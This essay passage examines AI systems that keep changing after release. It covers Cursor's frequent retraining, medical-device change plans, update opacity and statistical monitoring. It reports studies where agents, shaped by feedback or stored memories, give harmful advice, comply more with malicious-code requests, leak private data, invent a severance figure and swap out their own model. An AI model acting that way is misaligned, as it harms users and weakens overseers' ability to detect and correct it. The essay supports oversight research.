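Shao and colleagues tested for this kind of behaviour with 40 invented cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. They gave seven leading models a record of past actions and the feedback each had received, then a new request. In more than 60% of cases, models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had scored well before, even though it went against the interests of the user or the business. One medical agent, whose record showed good feedback for reassurance, suggested deep breathing to a person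 who had been shot. The researchers wrote most of these histories by hand to favour the harmful choice, so the 60% figure isn't an estimate of how often this happens in real use.

Programmers would be especially unlikely to report that an agent had become more willing to do harm. Most never ask for malicious code, and those who do would want the agent to comply. Shao and colleagues found that several open models became less safe after training on tasks the models had generated themselves. In the models they tracked, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. Those models weren't learning from live users, and nothing Cursor has published suggests that Composer has changed in this way.

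Cursor expects feedback to improve as agents take on longer jobs, because a user who comes back after several hours judges a complete result instead of a single edit. That should expose some of the faults that take longer to appear. Longer jobs would also lengthen the training cycle, which Cassano says Cursor is shortening for now but will eventually have to extend. The company is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. If a programmer changed jobs, what she had learned about Composer might then no longer apply, even if the product had the same name.

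### What users are told, and whether they can pin a version

Cursor released the five-hourly versions "behind Auto", an option that lets the company choose the model for each request. Users can also pick a model by name, and the difference matters to anyone tracking what they are using.

In late April 2026, a user complained in *Extreme fluctuations in Composer 2 performance* (2026), a thread on Cursor's forum, that Composer 2 had been superb three days earlier and was now going in circles. He suspected that the cause was a new version every five hours, and wrote that he couldn't rely on a model that might be different tomorrow. A staff member called this a myth and replied that Composer 2 was a fixed version, although the routing and infrastructure around it sometimes changed.

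The two accounts are compatible if only people who choose Auto get the frequently retrained versions. That is the most natural reading, but the reply didn't explain it. Cassano, discussing Composer 2 soon after its launch, said that Cursor was shipping a new version every few hours and didn't mention any such distinction, so a user could easily be confused.

The staff member did find real faults in the user's session. Stray non-English characters had appeared in the output, the model had returned several empty responses, the session had reached a usage limit, and the conversation had grown very long. The user had noticed a real problem but apparently misjudged its cause.

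Another user noticed a real change of model. In *Cursor behavior changed*, jean-luc had worked with Cursor almost daily since early June 2026. That summer, he noticed within days that its tone had become messier and more slangy and that it was damaging earlier work. Staff replied that the likeliest explanation was that many of his requests under Auto had moved to a larger, new model. He did better than the participants in the face-recognition experiment, but he had two months of experience, and a different model's writing style is probably easier to notice than one five-hour adjustment. He had also asked to be told when changes were coming and why. Staff answered that Cursor doesn't disclose exactly which model Auto uses.

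In a third complaint, *Composer 2.5 degradation or redirect*, Alex0 (2026) was certain that Composer 2.5 had become much worse after June 20 and suspected a secret switch to a cheaper model. Staff checked the routing records and found that he had received Composer 2.5 throughout. He then suggested that the system prompt might have changed. This was a reasonable question, since a changed instruction had made Claude Code worse that same spring, but staff did not answer it and replied only that routing and model serving had stayed the same.

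Staff also told him that they couldn't diagnose a general report that the model "got worse" without a specific bad response. That is fair, but a gradual shift in behaviour produces this kind of report. Cursor's training system might still detect the shift by pooling millions of reactions, if those reactions change in a way the system measures.

According to Cursor's *Available models*, the company by default hides the name of the model that answers under Auto so that people judge results on merit, but a team's administrator can display it. In *Which models are behind Cursor Auto mode?* (2026), a paying customer asked whether Cursor would tell users about changes to the set of models. Staff replied that there was no public list and that the set varied with a customer's plan and with capacity. They passed the request on and, as in jean-luc's case, recommended choosing a named model for predictable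 behaviour.

Business customers have more control. According to Cursor's *Model and Integration Management*, the company doesn't immediately switch on new models for all enterprise teams, but teams can opt in. Cursor's *Model controls, spend management, and usage analytics* adds that an enterprise can block new model versions by default. Automations, which run agents without a programmer starting each job, use a named version of Composer until someone changes it. In *Add "Auto" and "Latest Composer" model options to Automations*, T.H found changing the version tedious and asked for a setting that would always use the newest one. That would save work, but the model could then change without anyone choosing the change.

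A customer can pin a named version of Composer but won't necessarily get it. In spring 2026, letters-s_s complained in *Cursor is changing models without warning and sometimes mid task*, and staff acknowledged a known class of bugs that could silently override a user's choice of model. They had shipped several fixes in March but hadn't found every cause.

Cursor explains its named releases. Its announcement of Composer 2.5, for example, described new training methods, including feedback in words. A programmer who reads such an announcement can at least see that she has something to relearn. People who get a new version through Auto have no comparable notice, and displaying the model's name wouldn't help if versions released five hours apart shared it.

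Many of the people affected may have had no part in the training. Cursor turns on Privacy Mode by default for teams, and promises in its *Data Use & Privacy Overview* not to train on customers' data while that mode is on. A bank's programmers who used Auto could therefore receive a model shaped by the reactions of hobbyists and small firms. If the programmers' work differed from those users' work, a change that annoyed the programmers would produce no signal in the training data.

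Cursor's approach still seems unusually fast. Cognition, which makes coding agents, writes that feedback from production directly drives its training runs, but it describes retraining after its engineers have studied the problems, not a live update every few hours. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for Composer, told Sequoia Capital that he expects other application companies to train models on their own products too. Fireworks sells that service, so he has a commercial interest in the prediction.

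### Agents that change through memory and saved skills

An agent with fixed weights can still change by keeping notes on past jobs, saving code to reuse as tools, or rewriting its own instructions. A customer who has pinned the model may not see these changes in the version name. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reports tests in which agents replaced their underlying model without being asked.

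Stored experience can make an agent much more likely to comply with harmful requests. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B, work through three rounds of ordinary software problems and summarize the strategies it had used. They then asked it for malicious code, with and without those summaries. With the summaries, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests it complied with successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. It presumably tried and failed on most of the remaining 25%.

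That was a single agent, but *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in seven models. In the main experiments, the agents stored experience only from harmless tasks, such as navigating websites or doing household chores in a simulator. At each step of a new task, the agent retrieved the three most relevant items from this store. The researchers then measured how often it carried out harmful requests. In their first experiment, which used a fixed store of experience, the rate rose for every model on all three sets of tests.

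A longer prompt can itself affect a model, so Zhao and colleagues added a control in a second experiment. They removed the stored experience and lengthened the ordinary instructions to fill the same space. These are the shares of harmful browser tasks that the agents carried out:

| Model | No stored experience | With stored experience | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
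| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The longer instructions made little difference, so the content of the memories must have caused most of the rise. Taken alone, Claude's five-point increase could be chance, but chance is a poor explanation for a pattern that is consistent across models.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop in safety to the memories being all about completing tasks. If an agent has stored many ways to complete a task and none to decline one, its prompt is full of examples of acting. Some memories were harmless in their original setting but dangerous in the new one, such as how to light something in a kitchen. Others were generic steps, such as opening a container and placing an object inside. Retrieving more memories at once made the agents even less safe.

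Some of the increase reflects greater competence rather than weaker caution. In these cases, the memories mainly helped an agent produce output in the right format, so it could finish a harmful task it had previously failed at. This accounted for up to 39% of the cases that turned unsafe in the household tests, though usually less. An overseer may have mistaken such an agent's earlier failures for good behaviour, and would discover the mistake only when the agent became more competent.

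The agents' rate of harmful actions rose early and stayed high as they gained experience, and in runs of up to 800 steps it kept getting worse. Storing examples of refusals helped, but the agents then began to refuse harmless requests. Users would notice these refusals and complain, but they would be much less likely to notice the harmful actions. A developer who responded mainly to complaints could therefore remove the refusals and leave the agent less safe.

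Saved tools carry a related risk. In Shao and colleagues' tests, agents built on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases. A tool that is safe for its original task may expose private data when the agent uses it for a different one.

### Separating memory from a changing workload

An agent that has been in use for a year may behave worse because of what it has stored or because people now give it harder work. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, show how easily an overseer could confuse the two causes. They ran an email assistant through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company, ending in August 2001, as the firm approached collapse. Violations such as leaking private information accumulated over the months, but they also accumulated for an assistant with no memory,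 because the emails had become more numerous and more sensitive.

To isolate the effect of the agent's memory, the researchers saved copies of it after different numbers of interactions. They gave the agent the same requests with each copy, without letting it store anything new, and again with no memory. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent handled the same request safely without memory and the unsafe content could have come from what it had retrieved.

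By this measure, violations rose as memory grew, both in office assistants with several kinds of memory and in agents like OpenClaw, which runs on a user's own computer and stores its memory in plain text files. Shuffling the order of past interactions made little difference, so the main cause was what the agents had accumulated. Nobody had attacked the agents or planted anything in their memories. For the strongest tests, the researchers chose requests that had caused trouble in a pilot, so those rates would overstate the danger in everyday use. With randomly chosen requests, violations were less frequent but still rose as memory grew.

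The individual failures can look harmless. In one, an assistant processed two emails, one offering an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other offering a colleague £25,000, and summarized them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, it promised £20,000, a figure in neither email. In an example from a medical practice, the assistant answered a diabetic patient's question about medication with details from another diabetic patient's records.

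An overseer can read a text file, compare it with last month's copy and restore the old one, which gives her some advantages she wouldn't have with a retrained model. But reading may not be enough. Zhao and colleagues' agents became less safe even when all their memories came from harmless tasks, and the severance summary was accurate. She would learn more by running a fixed set of requests against the current memory and an earlier copy, as long as the set included requests the agent should refuse, since her daily work probably contains very few of them.

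## Medical AI and the approval of changes in advance

A medical regulator approves the version of a device that its manufacturer tested. Traditional approval assumes that the device then stays the same, according to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*. An AI device that keeps learning may diverge from the version the regulator reviewed, a risk that *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* describes.

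Forbidding changes wouldn't make the device safe, though, because its patients and the equipment around it change anyway. A breast-screening AI tested in Scotland began flagging about three times as many women, even though nobody had changed it.

### A mammography upgrade that tripled an AI's recall rate

Researchers ran Mia, a commercial program that reads mammograms, on 55,916 past examinations from the screening service in Grampian, in north-east Scotland. Mia scores each examination and recommends recalling the woman for more tests if the score reaches a threshold. With the manufacturer's preset threshold, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled. Nobody had previously evaluated Mia on images from the model of mammography machine the service used.

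The manufacturer, Kheiron, used some of the examinations to set a higher threshold for Grampian. This exposed a second problem, which was that Mia's recall rate had jumped at four of the five machines partway through the three years of records. The researchers traced the jumps to an upgrade of the machines' own software.

| Monthly recall rate | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
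| Mia, with one threshold for Grampian | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First radiologist to read each examination | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

The service upgraded the four machines at different times, so a change in the women is an unlikely explanation. The radiologists' accuracy didn't fall either.

Kheiron then set separate thresholds, 0.27 for the old software and 0.43 for the new. On the 45,444 examinations that it hadn't used to set them, Mia's recall rate was 13.0%, compared with 48.3% at the preset threshold. (The paper's key points give the fall as 47.7% to 13.0%, but the 47.7% comes from the full set of examinations.) At the higher thresholds, Mia flagged 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening instead of 298. The first radiologists had caught 261 while recalling 5.4% of women. Mia would also have flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, although the paper's breakdown of these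 adds up to 48 of 139.

Recalibrating required data that a working clinic might not have. Too few cancers had been found since the upgrade, so the researchers gave Kheiron 35 more cases from one machine. The service found about eight cancers per 1,000 examinations, so a clinic would need some 4,300 examinations to collect 35.

The study used past records, so Mia's advice didn't affect any of these women. If Mia had been in use, radiologists would soon have noticed that it was flagging about three women in ten instead of one. An upgrade that lowered its scores would have been harder to notice, because radiologists would have seen fewer false alarms and some of the missed cancers might not have been found for years.

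One product at one service can't show how common this is, but the conditions for it are widespread. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covers 498 machines, most of those in the UK's screening programme, and reports a range of software versions and image settings, but it didn't measure how AI performed on them. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examines seven factors, including the version of the machine and how firmly it compresses the breast. These affected both AI and radiologist readings, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads*.

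### Approving a change before anyone makes it

Kheiron had to adjust Mia to keep it useful. If manufacturers needed a new approval for every significant adjustment, they might put off making adjustments. In the United States, a manufacturer can instead ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve certain future changes along with the device. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes and how it will test them. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022.

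The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) set out in detail what a plan should contain. The FDA issued the current edition under the same title in August 2025, and its summary describes the same three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, add that the new edition explains what labelling must cover and when a change still needs a new application, as the 2024 text did. FDA guidance consists of recommendations, so a manufacturer can propose another way to meet the law.

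A plan begins with a *description of modifications*. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining on new data or accepting images from another make of scanner. The manufacturer should also state in the list how often updates will come, and whether every hospital will get the same one or a version adapted to its own patients. The device must keep its intended use.

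The *modification protocol* describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the new version and release it. It must set the pass mark in advance. If a version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release that change.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when one becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software to reduce false alarms, provided that its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it catches, stays within a set margin of the original's. The manufacturer can release a version that meets this condition to hospitals with new labelling and a notice to users. In another scenario, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would need a new application to claim this, because the plan contained no method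 for testing predictions.

The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified version. Suppose the original catches 90% of emergencies, a new version passes if it is no more than 2 points worse than the version it is compared with, and each update loses 1.5 points. Every update would pass a comparison with the version before it, and after four updates the device would catch only 84%. A comparison with the original would stop the second update. The comparison with the last version is also needed. If one update raised sensitivity to 95% and the next returned it to 90%, the device would be as good as the original, but nurses who had learned to rely on the better version would miss emergencies they expected it to catch.

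The third part, the *impact assessment*, weighs the benefits and risks of each change and examines how the changes interact and what they do together. This kind of analysis might have helped OpenAI before it released the flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025.

Such a plan could have covered Mia's new thresholds, since the FDA lists new versions of imaging equipment among the changes a manufacturer can plan for. But Kheiron would still have had no warning of the upgrade, which another company had made to another product, so somebody would still have had to notice the jump in recalls. The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor their devices after release, and suggests they say in advance what would trigger retraining, such as drift in the incoming data.

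### What users should hear about a change

According to the FDA, the labelling should tell users that the device has an authorized plan, so they know that an update may change how it performs or how they should use it. After a change, the manufacturer should update the labelling to summarize the device's current performance, any differences in performance, and the data behind the change. The law goes further than the guidance, since it allows the FDA to require labelling for safe use as the device changes, and notices if the device doesn't work as intended.

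ChatGPT's users would have learned more from a notice like this than from most of OpenAI's release notes. It might still not help the doctor who uses the readmission predictor. If the summary gave only the rise in accuracy from 95% to 98%, she would have no reason to be more careful with elderly patients.

An appendix to the 2024 text lists questions for manufacturers to consider, some of which come closer to what she needs. The FDA asks how the manufacturer will identify changes in performance among particular groups of patients, whether users can read the new labelling before they install an update, whether they can decline the update, and whether there are criteria for a rollback. It also asks whether the manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data on the new version and tell users about clinically important differences. Seeing for which of her own past patients the new predictor gives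 a different result would be much like watching two versions play the same board in the gridworld experiment.

Not every question applies to every device, and none is about whether users can predict the new version's mistakes. The FDA does ask whether a change calls for usability testing, so a manufacturer could choose to measure how well users predict those mistakes.

### A lung-disease device that changed under its plan

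Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, without surgery. When the FDA authorized the device, it also authorized a plan for changing it. The plan defines the types of change allowed and how to develop, test and control them. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update that the manufacturer made under this plan.

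The new version had to meet the same overall targets as the original for sensitivity and for specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the device correctly clears). The manufacturer divided its data so that no patient appeared in both the training and the test sets. It also had to compare the two versions in subgroups of patients and confirm that the new one was not worse by more than an accepted margin.

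The subgroup test is the most useful part for an overseer. A similar test would have caught the fault in the doctor's predictor if the developer had chosen age as one of the subgroups. But a device's totals can stay almost the same while many individual answers change, as happened with the interval cancers in the Norwegian mammography study.

Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024, only 28 (16.7%) had such a plan, and 15 of those were in radiology, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that the FDA had authorized more than 1,247 AI devices in all by mid-2025. Most of them probably had no such plan.

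These figures don't show whether any authorized device learns continually in use. Fibresolve doesn't, because its model is locked, meaning it stays the same until the manufacturer releases an update. The FDA says it will consider plans in which software makes the changes automatically, but calls this an evolving area. It suggests manufacturers limit how far automatic updates can go and talk to the agency before applying. All the examples in its 2024 text are hypothetical.

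The approach is spreading nonetheless. The FDA has drafted a similar policy for medical devices in general. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalized principles for agencies that want to adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. Devices built on generative AI may need a different approach, and an FDA discussion paper (2026) invites comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

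### The EU's rules for systems that continue to learn

The EU's AI Act also allows for planned changes. A developer must put a high-risk system through a *conformity assessment* before selling it, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. But under Article 43, if a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the developer determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. An independent body assesses most AI medical devices in the EU, so an outsider would review the planned changes there too.

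The Act has much less detail on how to test a planned change than the FDA's guidance. The developer must describe the changes and how it will keep the system compliant, but the Act doesn't specify comparisons with earlier versions. The instructions for use must include the planned changes, so hospitals should at least know what kinds of change to expect.

Article 15 deals with *feedback loops*, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. The doctor's predictor could easily develop one. Suppose that 30% of frail patients would return to hospital within a month without the follow-up programme, but only 10% do with it. The doctor enrols everyone whose predicted risk is above 20%. If the predictor learns from her results, it will estimate frail patients' risk at 10% and stop recommending them for the programme. Once they lose their places, their return rate will rise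 back to 30%. A test on the hospital's recent records wouldn't reveal the problem, because only 10% of the frail patients in those records returned.

Under the Act, developers must reduce the risk of such loops as far as possible and take measures against those that remain. Here, for example, they could record who had been in the programme and account for this when retraining.

Article 14, on human oversight, also requires developers to help overseers stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article doesn't specify how quickly overseers' understanding should catch up after an update. Monitoring after sale could reveal what they need to relearn, but the Act leaves open whether hospitals will supply the data.

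None of these duties applies to medical AI yet. They are part of the Act's rules for high-risk AI, which legislators have postponed to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU's separate regulation on medical devices already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale, and for many devices an independent body has to approve changes that could affect safety or performance.

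### Hatherley's argument about update opacity

Even a well-tested update with an accurate notice may leave a doctor wondering why the device now gives a different answer. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley calls this *update opacity*. As Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, defines it, update opacity occurs when experts can't say why the current version of a model gives one output for an input when an earlier version gave another. The argument runs roughly as follows:

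1. Patients, technology and behaviour change, so developers need to update models to keep them accurate.
2. Small changes in the training data, or even in their order, can alter a model's answers a great deal, so a new version will sometimes contradict the old one.
3. The newer answer isn't always the better one.
4. People learn when to rely on a model by using it, and an update can make what they have learned wrong.
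5. People can't see why the new version answers differently.

Hatherley concludes that users will find it harder to tell whether a changed answer is an improvement and may take longer to relearn when to trust the system. The same problem can arise at a single point in time. If two hospitals have each retrained a device on their own patients, a doctor who works at both may get different diagnoses for identical cases.

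The first three premises are well supported. Mia needed new thresholds after the machines changed, and the comparisons of language models described earlier found many questions that older versions got right and newer ones got wrong. For the fourth, Hatherley relies on the experiment by Bansal and colleagues and says that updates caused steep drops in team performance, but only the incompatible updates did.

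The step from the fifth premise to slower relearning is the weakest, because nobody has tested it. The workers who played with Marvin never found out why it failed on certain objects, but they learned which objects to watch for, and did so again after the update. Perhaps a doctor also needs to know only where the new version fails. Hatherley could reply that knowing why it fails helps a doctor with cases she hasn't seen yet. If she knew that the new predictor didn't use the number of medicines a patient took, she could guess that it would underestimate the risk for patients taking 12, before any of them were readmitted.

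Doctors may also face these contradictions less often than the argument implies. A doctor sees only the new version's answer, so she will notice a conflict only if she remembers a very similar patient from before the update. More often, she won't know that the old version would have disagreed. Her outdated mental model is therefore a more serious worry than the question of which answer to believe.

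Hatherley argues that the doctor also can't simply trust whichever version is more reliable, because reliability depends on which patients one considers. Her new predictor is better for patients as a whole but worse for the elderly, so she would still have to decide which group to count.

Hatherley also considers the objection that people are just as opaque. Specialists change their minds, and medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. He responds that such changes cause trouble among people too, as when advice on protective equipment kept changing early in the COVID-19 pandemic. But a colleague can explain why her advice has changed, her judgement is less likely to shift because of a trivial difference in what she has learned, and she affects far fewer patients. The first contrast is weaker for language models, which can also answer questions. Their explanations may not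 describe what actually produced the advice, but people sometimes misreport their reasons too.

Hatherley finds a weakness in each of the remedies he considers:

| Remedy | Hatherley's main objection |
|---|---|
| Software that explains single outputs | It explains only the current version, and only approximately |
| General documentation of the model | Developers often fail to revise it, and it is too broad for individual decisions |
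| Testing the updated model | A better model doesn't guarantee a better team |
| Explanations of why two versions gave different answers | They would also be approximate, and could overload users |
| A card describing each update | It becomes impractical if updates come every other day |
| Training for a high compatibility score | It can limit gains in accuracy, and the right answer isn't always known |

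Some of these objections are weaker than they look. An update card with a warning to be careful with elderly patients wouldn't explain the model's reasoning, but it would solve the doctor's most urgent problem. Hatherley himself suggests that such cards could describe changes in the error boundary. They would work best for devices like Fibresolve, whose manufacturer releases separate updates after testing them on subgroups.

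Hatherley thinks an *interpretable* model, which is simple enough for users to follow how it reaches its answers, may often be the best option for high-stakes work. Such models may be less accurate, but he points out that researchers dispute how often this is true. He adds that people and a slightly less accurate model could still perform better together if the people understood its updates.

That may suit a predictor that uses a dozen facts from a patient's record better than a program that reads mammograms. Even a simple model can change in complicated ways, as Bansal and colleagues found when they retrained logistic regression on hospital records. A doctor could look up how every weight had changed and still have trouble working out which of her patients the model now got wrong.

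## How often to check a system that keeps changing

Hatherley thought that cards describing each update would become impractical if updates came every other day. Cursor could release a new version of its coding agent every five hours. Suppose an overseer does a weekly review of an agent that changes this quickly. Each review covers about 34 updates. She starts on Monday morning with the version then in use, and needs two days to test it and decide what to do.

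If harmful changes arrive evenly through the week, the next review begins an average of 3.5 days after each one, and the decision takes another two days. The company releases about 26 more versions in those 5.5 days. The 5.5-day average assumes that every review catches every harmful change. If each review has a 50% chance of catching one, the average delay rises by a week, to 12.5 days.

### How old the overseer's information is

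Engineers have a similar problem when a distant sensor reports to a control room. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) surveys research on a measure of how stale the control room's knowledge is. If the newest report received describes the sensor at time u, the *age of information* at time t is t − u. The age grows by a day every day and drops when a newer report arrives. The overseer's results describe Monday's version, so their age is two days when she finishes a review and nine days just before she finishes the next.

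If reviews start Y days apart and each takes T days, the average age is

E[Y²] / (2E[Y]) + T,

where E means the average. With Y = 7 and T = 2 this gives 5.5 days, the same as the average wait for a harmful change. Because Y is squared, irregular reviews do worse. If she alternated between gaps of 2 and 12 days, she would still review once a week on average, but her information would be 7.3 days old on average. *Information Latency* (2026), a paper on the economics of delayed information, likewise finds that neither average delay nor average frequency is enough to judge an information system.

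Trying to review more versions can make an overseer's information older. In a standard queue model, versions arrive at random and she reviews them in order, taking an average of one day each. By the formula in *From Information Freshness to Semantics of Information and Goal-oriented Communications*, a survey by Luo, Delfani and colleagues (2025), the average age of her information is lowest, about 3.5 days, when she is busy a little over half the time. If she is busy 90% of the time, it is about ten days, because versions wait so long for review. With 34 versions a week, she would never catch up. According to the survey, taking the newest item first usually gives fresher information than taking items in order. An overseer with a backlog should therefore review the latest version and return to older ones only to investigate harm they may have done.

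Age doesn't show whether anything important has changed. Luo and colleagues describe two refinements. *Version age* is the number of versions the receiver is behind, which ranges from about 10 to 43 for the weekly reviewer. The *age of incorrect information* counts only the time when the receiver's belief is wrong. If none of the 34 updates moved the agent's error boundary, this second measure would stay at zero however old her last review was. It is close to mental-model lag, except that in these models the receiver corrects its belief as soon as a report arrives, and people usually take longer.

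### What a check costs and what it is worth

More frequent checks cost more, so there is a best interval. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, derive a simple rule for it. Suppose a check costs c, and the weekly cost of relying on outdated information grows by a for every week since the last check. Checking every h weeks then costs on average

c/h + ah/2

a week, which is lowest when h = √(2c/a). If a check costs $2,000 and a is $1,000, the best interval is two weeks. If the system drifts four times as fast, a is four times as large and the interval falls to one week. So a system that drifts four times as fast needs checks only twice as often. The rule assumes that checks are accurate enough for sampling error to matter little.

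They didn't know these costs for a real agent, so they couldn't calculate the best interval for checking it, but they did estimate how quickly evidence about it goes out of date. The agent conducts video job interviews for the recruiting firm micro1. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, about one a fortnight, between March and August 2026. After about five weeks without a check, the firm's uncertainty about the agent's reliability would have been as large as the biggest change in reliability it had seen around a software release. Because there were only 14 batches, the margin of error on the five-week estimate is wide, from 1 to 21 weeks.

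The largest jump in the scores came in late May, seven weeks after the last release. The cause may have been a setting outside the firm's change log, an unannounced change by the model's supplier, or a different mix of candidates. A company that checked its agent only after its own releases could have missed the jump.

Checks also do little good if nobody acts on the findings. The firm got new findings every fortnight but changed the software in use only three times in five months. Zhang and Esposito suspect that the firm lacked repairs rather than information, although a policy of bundling changes into a few releases would produce the same pattern. If the weekly overseer isn't authorized to order a rollback, then by reviewing the agent daily she would mostly learn sooner about problems she can't fix.

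### Comparing with a version that stays the same

As in the example of the intensive-care alarm, small losses can add up unnoticed if the company compares each version only with the one before. Suppose each of the week's 34 updates loses 1% of the agent's performance. Then

0.99³⁴ ≈ 0.71,

so by the end of the week the agent has only 71% of its original performance. Comparing each version with a *reference version*, an approved version that the company keeps unchanged, would expose the decline.

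Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this problem, which they call bio-creep, in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The term comes from drug trials, where a series of drugs that are each "not much worse" than the last can end up much worse than the first. In one simulation, a developer kept proposing slightly worse versions of a diagnostic program. Sensitivity and specificity both fell from about 79% to 72% under a rule that compared each version with the last approved one, while comparing each with the first version kept both at about 78%.

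But the first version becomes a poor reference once the system has improved. In another simulation, the program started at about 70% on both measures, and the proposed versions improved for a while before alternately getting worse and better. The rule that compared each proposal with the first version accepted more than 40 of the 99 proposals, many of them worse than the versions they replaced, and the program finished at 75%. A stricter rule, which compared each proposal with every version approved so far, accepted about two, and the program finished at 80%.

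Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, give a starker invented example. A robot's success rate on a task rises from 30% to 90% and then falls to 26%. The final version is within five points of the first, so it would pass a comparison with the first version even though the robot has lost everything it learned. They propose replacing the reference version only when a test shows with high confidence that the new version is at least as good. The FDA's approach of comparing each new version with both the original and the previous one would catch this fall if it happened in one update, but could miss it if it were spread over 50 small ones.

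The overseer may also need a comparison with the version she last studied. Her mental model is based on that version, so the comparison would best show her what she has to relearn.

### How many cases a comparison takes

Even one comparison can take a lot of work. Suppose the reference version fails on 2% of cases and the company wants to know whether a new version fails on 3%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a rise, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, the number of cases it needs from each version is about

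n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 3,800.

If a person takes two minutes to judge a case, judging one version takes 127 hours. Judging all 34 versions every week would take more than 100 full-time staff. Detecting a larger change, such as a rise from 2% to 6%, takes much less work because it needs only about 370 cases from each version.

Testing both versions on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed. If the new version fails wherever the old one did and on another 1% of cases, about 780 shared cases are enough. This reduction disappears if the two versions' errors are unrelated. The number needed can also depend heavily on the method of analysis. In an example from Ma and Wu, a company wants to confirm that a robot's success rate on its old tasks has not fallen by more than five percentage points. A rule that ignores how often the versions agree needs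 4,229 pairs of trials for each comparison, while a rule that counts their disagreements needs only 117 if there are none.

### Testing again and again

Repeating a test creates another problem. If nothing is wrong and the company runs 34 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95³⁴ ≈ 82.5%.

Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that an ordinary test will eventually raise a false alarm if a company repeats it indefinitely. The company could make each test stricter to keep the chance of any false alarm in a week below 5%, but each test would then need about 7,900 cases from each version instead of 3,800.

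A *cumulative-sum test* avoids starting afresh with each version. It keeps a running total of how much worse the results are than expected. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives the usual formula:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ₀ − k),

with an alarm when Sᵢ exceeds a threshold h. Here xᵢ is 1 if the agent fails on case i and 0 if it succeeds, μ₀ is the normal failure rate, and k is an allowance for chance. To detect a rise from 2% to 3%, the company could set μ₀ at 0.02 and k at 0.005, half the difference. Each failure then adds 0.975 to the total and each success subtracts 0.025, but the total never goes below zero. At a 2% failure rate it tends to fall back towards zero, while at 3% it tends to climb.

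A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and slower detection. The averages in the table are approximate and assume that the company scores 200 cases from every version, or 960 a day.

| Threshold h | Time between false alarms at a 2% failure rate | Time to detect a rise to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 days | 11 hours |
| 8 | 2 weeks | 29 hours |
| 12 | 15 weeks | 2 days |

With the highest threshold, the company would learn of the rise in two days, instead of the weekly review's average of 5.5, and would investigate a false alarm three or four times a year. Testing 200 cases per version would be enough because the test combines evidence from successive versions. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) notes that the cumulative-sum test gives the best possible trade-off between false alarms and worst-case delay. That holds when the user knows the failure rates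 before and after the change, which a company seldom does. The test would also be slow to detect a rise to only 2.4%, because at that rate the total still tends to fall.

Cumulative-sum tests are much older than modern AI. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026) says that the first major use of the version for yes-or-no outcomes was to track whether the death rate among a surgeon's patients had risen. *KAISEN* (2026) tried the tests on models that predict 16 diseases, introducing a shift in each of 48 runs. Doubling the threshold cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but the tests caught 38 shifts instead of 41, and the median detection delay rose from zero to two monitoring periods.

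### Newer methods for monitoring AI

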